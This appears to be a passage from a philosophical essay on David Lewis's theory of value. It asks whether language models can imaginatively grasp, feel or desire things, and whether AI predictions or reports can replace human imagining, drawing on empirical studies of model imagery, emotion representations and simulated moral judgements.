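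In one sense, some models can be imaginatively acquainted with things. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave models and 100 people a task that psychologists have used to study mental images. In one item, you imagine a capital D, turn it ninety degrees to the left and attach a J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The researchers wrote 48 new items that could not have been in any model's training data. On a scale up to five, people averaged 2.85, GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65. With only minimal reasoning allowed, GPT-5 averaged 2.04. Another model, o3, did worse when the researchers had it generate a picture at each step.

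The models therefore seem to work the shapes out in words, or in something like words. People with aphantasia do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks, so success is not good evidence of a mental picture. Success does show some grasp of spatial layout, which Joan also uses when she places the neighbour between the car and the door. For a value such as fair treatment in court, much of the imagining is working out who would do what, so a model might come fairly close to acquaintance with it, though the tenant's fear of losing her home would still be a problem.

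Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, compared answers from 2,743 people and six language models to questionnaires about how vividly a person can imagine such things as a rising sun or the smell of fresh paint. On the questionnaire that covered several senses, people's ratings fell into clusters that matched the senses almost perfectly. The models' individual ratings looked plausible, but in most cases a model's ratings formed a single cluster.

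Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that the human pattern reflects memories built up through bodily experience. However, they instructed the models to play a range of characters, some with no mental imagery and others with extremely vivid imagery, so the study mostly measured how well the models could simulate differences between people. Neither the models' poor result nor a better one would show whether they were imagining anything.

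### Sensory concepts without senses

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares what models and people associate with words. The study used about 4,442 words that large groups of people had already rated on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, did not mention a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smell. Five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini each rated the words four times.

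Xu and colleagues then tested whether each model's ratings resembled an individual person's ratings less than two people's ratings resemble each other. They found no evidence that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons on dimensions not tied to a particular sense or to movement, 4 of 24 on sensory dimensions, and 2 of 20 on movement dimensions. All six of those sensory and movement results came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 also improved most over GPT-3.5 on dimensions related to vision. How strongly a dimension related to vision explained about 70 per cent of the variation in that improvement, compared with 26 per cent for the two Google models. The models in each pair probably differed in other ways too, so training on images may not account for all of GPT-4's advantage.

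These results fit the case against fairly well, since the models did worst where experience would seem to matter most. They did best on dimensions such as pleasantness, which are closer to value. But for arousal, Xu and colleagues asked how arousing "human beings think each word is". An anthropologist could answer the same kind of question about a village's favourite songs without being moved by any of them.

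Further training can also improve the match without giving a model new senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of words. They then used the model's ratings to measure how similar different concepts were, and compared the results with those from people's ratings. For English words, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings for movement also became closer to people's.

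Wu and colleagues describe this as a shift towards "more embodied, grounded patterns". The model had become better at giving the numbers that people give, but it still had no body and had smelled nothing, so "embodied" seems the wrong word. If people's ratings of 2,358 words can produce so much of the match, the match cannot be good evidence that the model imagines the smell of a flower.

A poor match with human answers is not conclusive either, because it can depend on the task. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to list four properties that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. People often mention feelings and other internal states, but the models did so much less and relied more on associated words. No model's pattern correlated with the human one at more than 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of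 people. When the models were asked instead for ratings on dimensions such as emotion and taste, the best one reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87.

So the models can produce much of the relevant information when asked, but are less likely to bring it up unprompted. This would handicap them in using Lewis's canonical method, because Joan has to think of the hospital appointment herself. Still, if a lawyer responded to the word "justice" with four legal terms, we wouldn't infer that she had never resented an injustice. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that models without the later training that turns them into assistants came somewhat closer to people, so some of the gap may come from how assistants answer.

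Engineers can also give a model more to draw on than text and images. *Beyond Omni* (2026) describes a model that takes in less-studied kinds of embodied sensory data. Its designers pair each input with a caption describing the physical information, then train the model to produce the caption from the input and to represent the two in similar ways. This weakens the simplest argument against imaginative acquaintance in artificial systems, because the model no longer has only sentences. Like Lewis's clock radio, it might form a template of a pattern after exposure to it. But the training rewards the model for keeping information that a caption can state, and Mary could have read every such caption without leaving her room.

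### Emotions in a lookup table

Feelings seem more relevant to valuing than smells do. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) looked for representations of emotions in a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without assistant training, using a method from Anthropic's earlier study of its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. He used Claude to write 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions, and recorded Gemma's internal activity as it processed them. He then computed a vector, or list of numbers, for each emotion by averaging the activity across its stories and subtracting the average for all emotions.

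The main way these vectors differed correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), reports correlations between 0.71 and 0.78 in six versions of Gemma 2. These results might suggest that the model has something like feelings, which it could consult when imagining a village.

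But Hollowell also found part of this pattern in each model's embedding table, which assigns fixed numbers to words and parts of words before the model does any processing. Vectors built from the table alone had correlations of about 0.5 with human ratings of pleasantness. The table contained hardly any information about how exciting the emotions are, though, and the match with people's ratings of excitement was much better after processing. Nobody thinks that a table of numbers feels or imagines anything, so a model can evidently represent quite a lot about how feelings relate to one another without having any.

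*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that a model that compresses human writing may inherit the relations among fear, anger and shame found in that writing, without having "an affective economy of its own". Better evidence that a model has emotions would be structure that tracked the model's own history and circumstances, and that the emotion concepts in its training text could not fully explain.

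Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, ask for different evidence. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up her decisions, and these changes last for a while. They think nothing comparable happens in Claude, and that Anthropic's researchers probably found representations of emotion *concepts*. They infer this largely from how such models work and do not report a test of their own. The inference may be too quick, since a model that writes out long reasoning processes what it has already written, so a fearful passage near the beginning could affect everything after it.

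Lewis requires desires but not emotions. A model without emotions would lack one common way that imagining affects what people want, but it might have others.

Stronger evidence would come from what happens inside a system when it imagines something. Researchers could ask a model with a temperature sensor to imagine a cold room. They could then check whether this partly reproduced the state that a real cold reading causes, and whether that state affected the model's choices as a cold reading would. A functionalist would have to take a positive result seriously. Conee could reply that the sensor had never given the model any experience of cold.

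### Wanting, and wanting to want

A system that was perfectly acquainted with something would still not value it if the system had no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have desires on most leading theories of desire. Their main example is an agent in a simulated town called Smallville. It started with a written goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, then invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

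On Robert Stalnaker's theory, an agent desires something if it is disposed to do what would probably achieve it if its beliefs were true. The party planner has that disposition. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett would ask whether attributing desires makes good sense of its behaviour, and its invitations are hard to explain otherwise. For Jerry Fodor, a desire is an internal representation with the right causal powers, and the sentence about the party in the agent's files seems to qualify. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less sure about a language model without an agent's files and plans, because its desires may not be stable enough.

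They also consider a puppet, which can behave as if it wanted something. The puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain what it does, so it has no desires of its own. The party planner seems to differ from a puppet in this respect, since no programmer decided which residents it would invite.

Some philosophers think that desire requires consciousness. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system that cannot feel pleasure has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could conceivably act from duty without any pleasure. They add that if aliens visited us, we could probably tell that they had desires before we knew whether they were conscious. These are good reasons to doubt the hedonic theory, but they don't show that an agent's goals are the kind of desire that matters to value.

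Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, though he may see nothing attractive in doing so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, and not through habit or malfunction. This explains what is missing in the radio case, but it leaves open whether the agent is attracted to its basic goals. The party planner's goal, for example, came from its initial description. Attraction to basic goals is the more important case, because if Joan values village life, she presumably wants to want it for its own sake.

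Lewis also requires the agent to desire to desire. One could write "You want to want your neighbours' company" in its files. If the sentence led the agent to try to become fonder of company, theories like Fodor's might count it as a second-order desire. But an agent that could edit its own files might satisfy this desire at once by adding "You want your neighbours' company", so its first-order and second-order desires would rarely conflict for long. People cannot edit their desires this way, which is why the unwilling smoker goes on craving cigarettes that he does not want to crave.

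The agent's second-order desire might also have nothing to do with acquaintance. If the programmer made the sentence permanent, the agent would desire to desire company whatever it imagined. It would still technically satisfy Lewis's definition, because it would have the desire under full acquaintance as well as without it. Some people's devotion to their children may be equally fixed. But one could not discover such an agent's values by asking it to imagine more. To test whether imagining mattered, one could leave the sentence out, have several copies of the agent explore village life in different amounts of detail, and see whether they differed in what they wanted to want.

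### Whose values

If no machine ever meets the condition, that does not change the value of village life, just as a black and white camera does not make lemons less yellow. Lewis's definition concerns what *we* are disposed to value, and Joan's dispositions stay the same whether or not a chatbot can imagine her street.

A machine that did meet the condition would be a harder case for the theory. Suppose it imagined village life as fully as any human being could but did not want to want it. If "we" included everything capable of valuing, village life would not be a value, and a company could abolish any value by building a machine that was indifferent to it. This is a strong reason not to read "we" so broadly. If "we" includes only those who share the speaker's dispositions, the machine is in the same position as Joan's brother Colin, and village life could be a value for Joan but not for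 the machine.

It also matters whose limits determine the fullest *possible* acquaintance. A model trained on text might fall far short of what humans can imagine and still have the fullest acquaintance possible for it, as might people who can hardly imagine the suffering of animals. If the model is not one of us, it is hard to see why human limits should apply to it. It might then have values of its own based on very little imagining. That would give Joan a reason to wonder what she owed the model, but not to change her mind about village life.

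A chatbot may still give Joan the answer that being known by her neighbours is valuable. On Egan's account, someone who sincerely judges this ascribes to herself a disposition to desire to desire it. If the chatbot has no such disposition, Joan should not treat the answer as the chatbot's own value judgement. At best, it is a prediction, possibly a correct one, of how people like her would respond if they imagined village life fully.

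## Whether predictions or reports can take the place of imagining

A chatbot that could not imagine anything might still correctly predict that Joan would value being known by her neighbours. Lewis's theory allows for this because it makes value depend on how human beings are disposed to respond, which anyone with good enough evidence about human beings could in principle find out. The chatbot might model how Joan's mind works, which would simulate imaginative acquaintance, or rely on facts about what people like her have come to value, which would replace it.

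Predicting Joan's response assumes that she has a definite one, rather than one that depends on which account of village life she reads first. Even if she does, the prediction has to be about people who have imagined the thing as fully as they can, and hardly anyone has recorded what such people value.

### What the records contain

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a system that learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly made by educated Americans paid to do small tasks online. It seems unlikely that many of them imagined each case at length. Ten million more such judgements would show more precisely how people respond to a short description, but not how they would respond after thinking the case through.

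Language models are already good at predicting quick judgements. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 Americans. Each person rated the appropriateness of 50 combinations of a behaviour and a place, such as crying on a bus, from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to those averages than any participant's own ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro later did better than 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 per cent.

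The models estimated the average rating, while the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a judgement of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared norm. This is plausible for belching in a lift but less so for value, because when Joan finds that she wants to want her neighbours' company, she is not guessing what other people want.

Larger models also tend to match quick human judgements better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with people's preferences in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare. On the reported trend, a model ten times as large would be about a fifth closer to those preferences. But if people would choose differently after fully imagining the crashes, a model could match their survey responses better while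 matching those later choices worse.

### Eighty, sixty, fifty

The problem could be large. Suppose researchers ask 100 people about living in a shared house with ten other adults, and find out whether each person wants to want it. 80 do after reading a one-paragraph description, 60 after reading a resident's long and honest account of a year there, and 50 after spending a month in the house.

A system that had learned only from the answers of people who read the paragraph would predict 80. The researchers could test it on new people who had read the same paragraph and find its predictions almost perfect, so the test would not reveal the problem.

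A system with all three results would have more to go on, but it would not be clear how to continue the series. The number fell by 20 and then by 10. If each fall is half the last, the next ones are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the number approaches 40:

80 − 20 − 10 − 5 − 2.5 − … = 40

If people learned everything that affects their response within a month in the house, the number stays at 50. Both patterns fit the three results exactly. The number might rise again if the first month is the hardest.

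The researchers could add a fourth stage after a year. If 45 people valued the house then, that would fit the halving pattern and count against a limit of 50, but the number might stay at 45 from then on. There is also no natural scale for measuring how far apart the stages are. Nobody knows whether a month in the house adds two or ten times as much acquaintance as the written account, so the apparent halving could be an accident of which stages the researchers chose.

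The totals also don't show who changed their minds. The final 50 might all come from the original 80, or 15 of them might have disliked the idea until they moved in. This matters if Joan wants to know whether *she* would value the house, and also for Lewis's theory if "we" includes only people who respond alike.

Knowing why people changed their minds would probably help more. Perhaps 20 had not thought about the washing-up rota until they read the account, and 10 others could not sleep in the house. The researchers could then ask what else residents discover only later, such as what happens when two of them stop speaking to each other. A system that had learned why people respond as they do might be able to predict their responses in conditions nobody had observed.

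There is some evidence that language models can roughly match people's verdicts without matching their reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two groups of people who judged a doctor. In some versions the doctor kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing, and in others reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Like people, the models mostly rated the doctor more favourably for reporting it. But people did not think reporting showed a stronger wish to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards the colleague. All five models gave higher ratings for the wish to help when the doctor reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and showed no consistent change in their ratings of hostility.

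Learning more about this doctor might change people's verdict by confirming or dispelling their suspicion of a grudge. A model whose first answer took no account of a possible grudge could easily fail to predict the change, even if that answer matched theirs. Close agreement on average can also hide errors in the verdicts themselves. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two older models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations.

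### After people have thought it over

Most tests of language models do not address considered judgements. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, published between 2020 and 2025, and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully selected scenarios.

A few recent studies come closer. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three annotators decide what someone should do in each of 100 everyday dilemmas, then decide again after reading the consequences of each option. Comparing a model's decisions with the annotators' second set would still be a weak test of considered judgement, because reading a list of consequences is only a small step towards imagining them. The study was mainly about fairness.

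Deliberative polls are a better source of considered judgements. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that the organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Average opinions often change substantially.

In 2017, South Korea held such a poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce it with six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model played 498 people from the original survey, based on each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated people read short summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six.

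Among the real participants who took a side, 57.0 per cent favoured resuming construction at the start, 59.3 per cent after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after three days of deliberation. The models' starting figures ranged from 29 to 89 per cent. Reading the summaries reduced support in five of the six models, by as much as 28 percentage points, and all six ended with a majority against resuming. The final figures were similar when the simulated participants could not see what the others had written, so the debate made little difference to the average.

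Some mismatch is unsurprising, since the real session was much richer than the simulated one. But a prediction that the first survey's results would not change would have been wrong by only about two percentage points. In this case, people's ordinary opinions were a good guide to their considered ones, at least on average. They were a bad guide in the invented example, and one cannot tell from the first set of answers whether they will be a good guide or not.

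When Jang and colleagues asked them directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. They could not reach that result by simulating the people involved. Recalling a recorded result is a good substitute for deliberation, but it is possible only if somebody has already held the poll.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used a similar American event from 2019. Five models simulated voters from the event, answering questions before and after reading balanced policy briefings. Among the real voters, hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on an eleven-point scale. Among GPT-5.1's simulated voters, it rose by 0.50 points. With three other models, it fell by about five to seven times as much as it did among the real voters, and with DeepSeek V3 it hardly changed.

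The real voters had met members of the other party as well as reading the briefings, so the comparison is not quite fair to the models. But in another test, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became 0.75 points less hostile. Real people are unlikely to think better of their political opponents after reading such articles, so the models were evidently not reproducing how people respond to what they read.

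The models did badly in these studies, which test considered judgements but not immersed ones. The Korean participants heard arguments about reactors but did not spend time living beside one. No one at either event was asked what they wanted to want.

### A stranger's rating

It is simpler to learn how people respond to an experience by asking someone who has had it. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested whether such reports can be more useful than imagining the experience oneself. According to Time, 33 undergraduate women each went on a five-minute speed date with a male student. Before the date, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile, which included his favourite film, food and college class. The others saw another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him. Each woman then predicted how much she would enjoy the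 date.

The women made more accurate predictions from the rating than from the profile. The published abstract gives a sample of 25 for this experiment, not 33. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that there were eight men, so the abstract probably excludes the first woman to date each man, who had no earlier rating to see. A second experiment had a similar result when 88 students predicted their reactions to an evaluation by another student. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the improvement at 30 to 60 per cent. Yet most participants expected the information about the event to be more useful.

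In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine having kidney disease and predict how happy they would be a year later, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of dialysis, some learned only that ten patients with an unnamed condition had an average happiness of 6.5, and some received both kinds of information. Those who had only the patients' rating gave the predictions closest to 6.5, followed by those who had both. Those who had only the description predicted the least happiness.

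Even people who knew only the rating expected to be less happy than the patients. In a later study, Walsh and Ayton invented a disease called piciloma so that nobody could have prior beliefs about it, and people still adjusted the ratings they received. They adjusted them just as much when the rating supposedly came from 1,000 patients instead of ten.

Walsh and Ayton could not check whether the students' predictions were correct, because the students did not have kidney disease. They treated the patients' average as the right answer, which assumes that the students would have adapted to the disease as well as the patients had. A student whose prediction differed from that average might still have been right about herself.

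People often imagine illness inaccurately, in ways that matter for Lewis's method. They concentrate on the illness and forget that they would still have friends and work, or they imagine the day of the diagnosis rather than life once they are used to dialysis. In earlier research that Walsh and Ayton review, drawing people's attention to how they would adapt improved their predictions, while exercises meant to widen their focus had little effect. People also overestimate feelings they are about to have. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, participants predicted stronger emotions than they reported when immersed in the scenes through virtual reality.

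So Joan might learn more about how content she would be in the village from one resident's rating than from carefully imagining life there. But the speed daters based their imagining on only a photograph and a profile. The experiment shows that a report can be a more accurate guide than imagining based on so little information, but it doesn't test reports against the fullest acquaintance possible.

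More importantly, enjoying a life is different from valuing it. The patients' average happiness was 6.5, close to the students' own average of 6.8. If happiness measured value in Lewis's sense, kidney disease would be almost as valuable as health, yet the patients presumably did not want to want kidney disease. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* argues that researchers can use happiness to measure subjective value when studying choices such as becoming a parent. This measure may be convenient, but it does not distinguish valuing a life from getting used to it.

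To replace imagining in Lewis's theory, a report would have to state whether someone who knows village life well wants to want it. Joan could ask ten residents, but people who hated village life may have left, and those who stayed may have changed. She would also have to decide whether the residents were enough like her. According to the National Science Foundation's record of the Harvard group's later work, people expect reports from friends to be more useful than reports from strangers, although the two were equally useful. This suggests that people respond fairly similarly to the kinds of event the group studied. Harvard Magazine notes that relying on such reports fails where responses vary widely, as Joan's and her brother's do.

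### An adviser that starts from your values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software modelled on Firth's ideal observer. The software would gather the facts relevant to the user's own principles and recommend what best fits those principles, rather than know and imagine everything as Firth's observer does. For example, someone who cares about animals might want to know which nearby restaurant buys from farms that treat them well. The software could check this in seconds, and its answer wouldn't depend on a green sign or a picture of a happy cow.

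The software's advice is always conditional on the user's principles. That makes it useful to people who know what they value and lack the time to act on it. But if a man values solitude because he has pictured a quiet Sunday, the software would take that attitude as its starting point and give him a list of remote cottages, whereas Lewis's condition is supposed to correct the attitude itself.

Giubilini and Savulescu also want the adviser to be free of emotion. They argue that emotions mainly save us calculation and draw our attention to morally important features of a situation, and that software could do both better. But they concede that on a broadly Humean view, judging something right involves an emotional approval that the adviser cannot supply. This is a large concession if the software is meant to stand in for an ideal observer, since on Firth's theory the observer's reaction is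 what makes an act right.

Giubilini and Savulescu quote Peter Singer on how a moral expert might decide whether to eat meat. Depending on her method, she might calculate the suffering involved, weigh conflicting duties, or try to put herself in the position of those affected. Giubilini and Savulescu think software could do the same things more efficiently. This is easy to believe about calculation, but faster processing doesn't show that software could put itself in the position of a hen. That depends on whether machines are capable of imaginative acquaintance.

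Their adviser could still help people meet Lewis's condition. Its advice might strike a user as so odd that he reconsidered his principles, and Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that it could use personal stories or games to encourage empathy. It could send the solitary man a hermit's diary before it sent him the cottages. He would then do the imagining himself, but the software would have a good deal of influence over his response because it chose the material.

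### The murderer's name

Suppose these practical problems disappeared and Joan could consult Svavarsdóttir's oracle, whose correct answers are as unwelcome as the murderer's name at the start of a thriller. On Svavarsdóttir's account, the usual method for discovering value would give Joan at least a vicarious experience of valuing village life, which the oracle's answer would not.

The comparison works because the reader chose the book wanting not to know the murderer's name, whereas a detective who expected another murder that night would be very glad to be told it. Someone asking about value can be in the reader's position, the detective's, or both.

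Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose using AI to reduce the effects of ignorance, confusion and bias on human moral judgements, and use kidney allocation as their test case. A patient on the waiting list wants the hospital to give the kidney to the right person. If an oracle could identify that person, it would be indefensible for the doctors to ignore it because they wanted to work through the question themselves. The choice involves balancing several values, which Lewis treats as a separate task, but it would be equally indefensible to ignore an oracle about the values being balanced.

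Similarly, a woman choosing a care home for her father, who can no longer speak, needs to know what *he* would value. She may want to imagine his days there because she loves him, and doing so may help her understand him better. But if the oracle said he would value a view of the railway more than a large room, she should ask for a room with that view, even if it is smaller.

Svavarsdóttir's suggestion is more convincing when someone is examining her own commitments. The woman who has spent her Saturdays cleaning for twenty years could learn from the oracle that she would not value cleanliness under ideal conditions. Lewis does not expect a judgement taken on trust to move her, so she might believe the oracle and keep cleaning. She would have the right answer without yet seeing anything in her life differently, and seeing it differently may be what she wanted when she asked.

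The answer may still be useful to her, since it might persuade her to spend one Saturday at the beach, where she could discover what she had been missing. A correct answer is even more obviously useful in the pineapple case, because the person can eat the fruit as soon as she hears that she would like it.

Learning the answer first could also distort how Joan imagines village life. If she already knew she would value it, she might dwell on the woman with the parcel and hurry past the wet Tuesday. She would do better to imagine the village first and consult the oracle afterwards. If its answer differed from hers, she would know she had missed something and could look for it.

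If a real predictor disagreed with Joan, she could not be sure which of them had missed something. A system that had learned from short answers might give a confident estimate that 80 per cent of people value shared houses, when only 50 per cent still do after a month in one. Joan might reasonably trust her own response more if she has imagined the nights as well as the dinners. So imagining can help check a prediction even when only the answer matters. But if her landlord needs a decision by Friday and she has not had time to imagine anything, she may still do best to follow the prediction, particularly if she can move out again.
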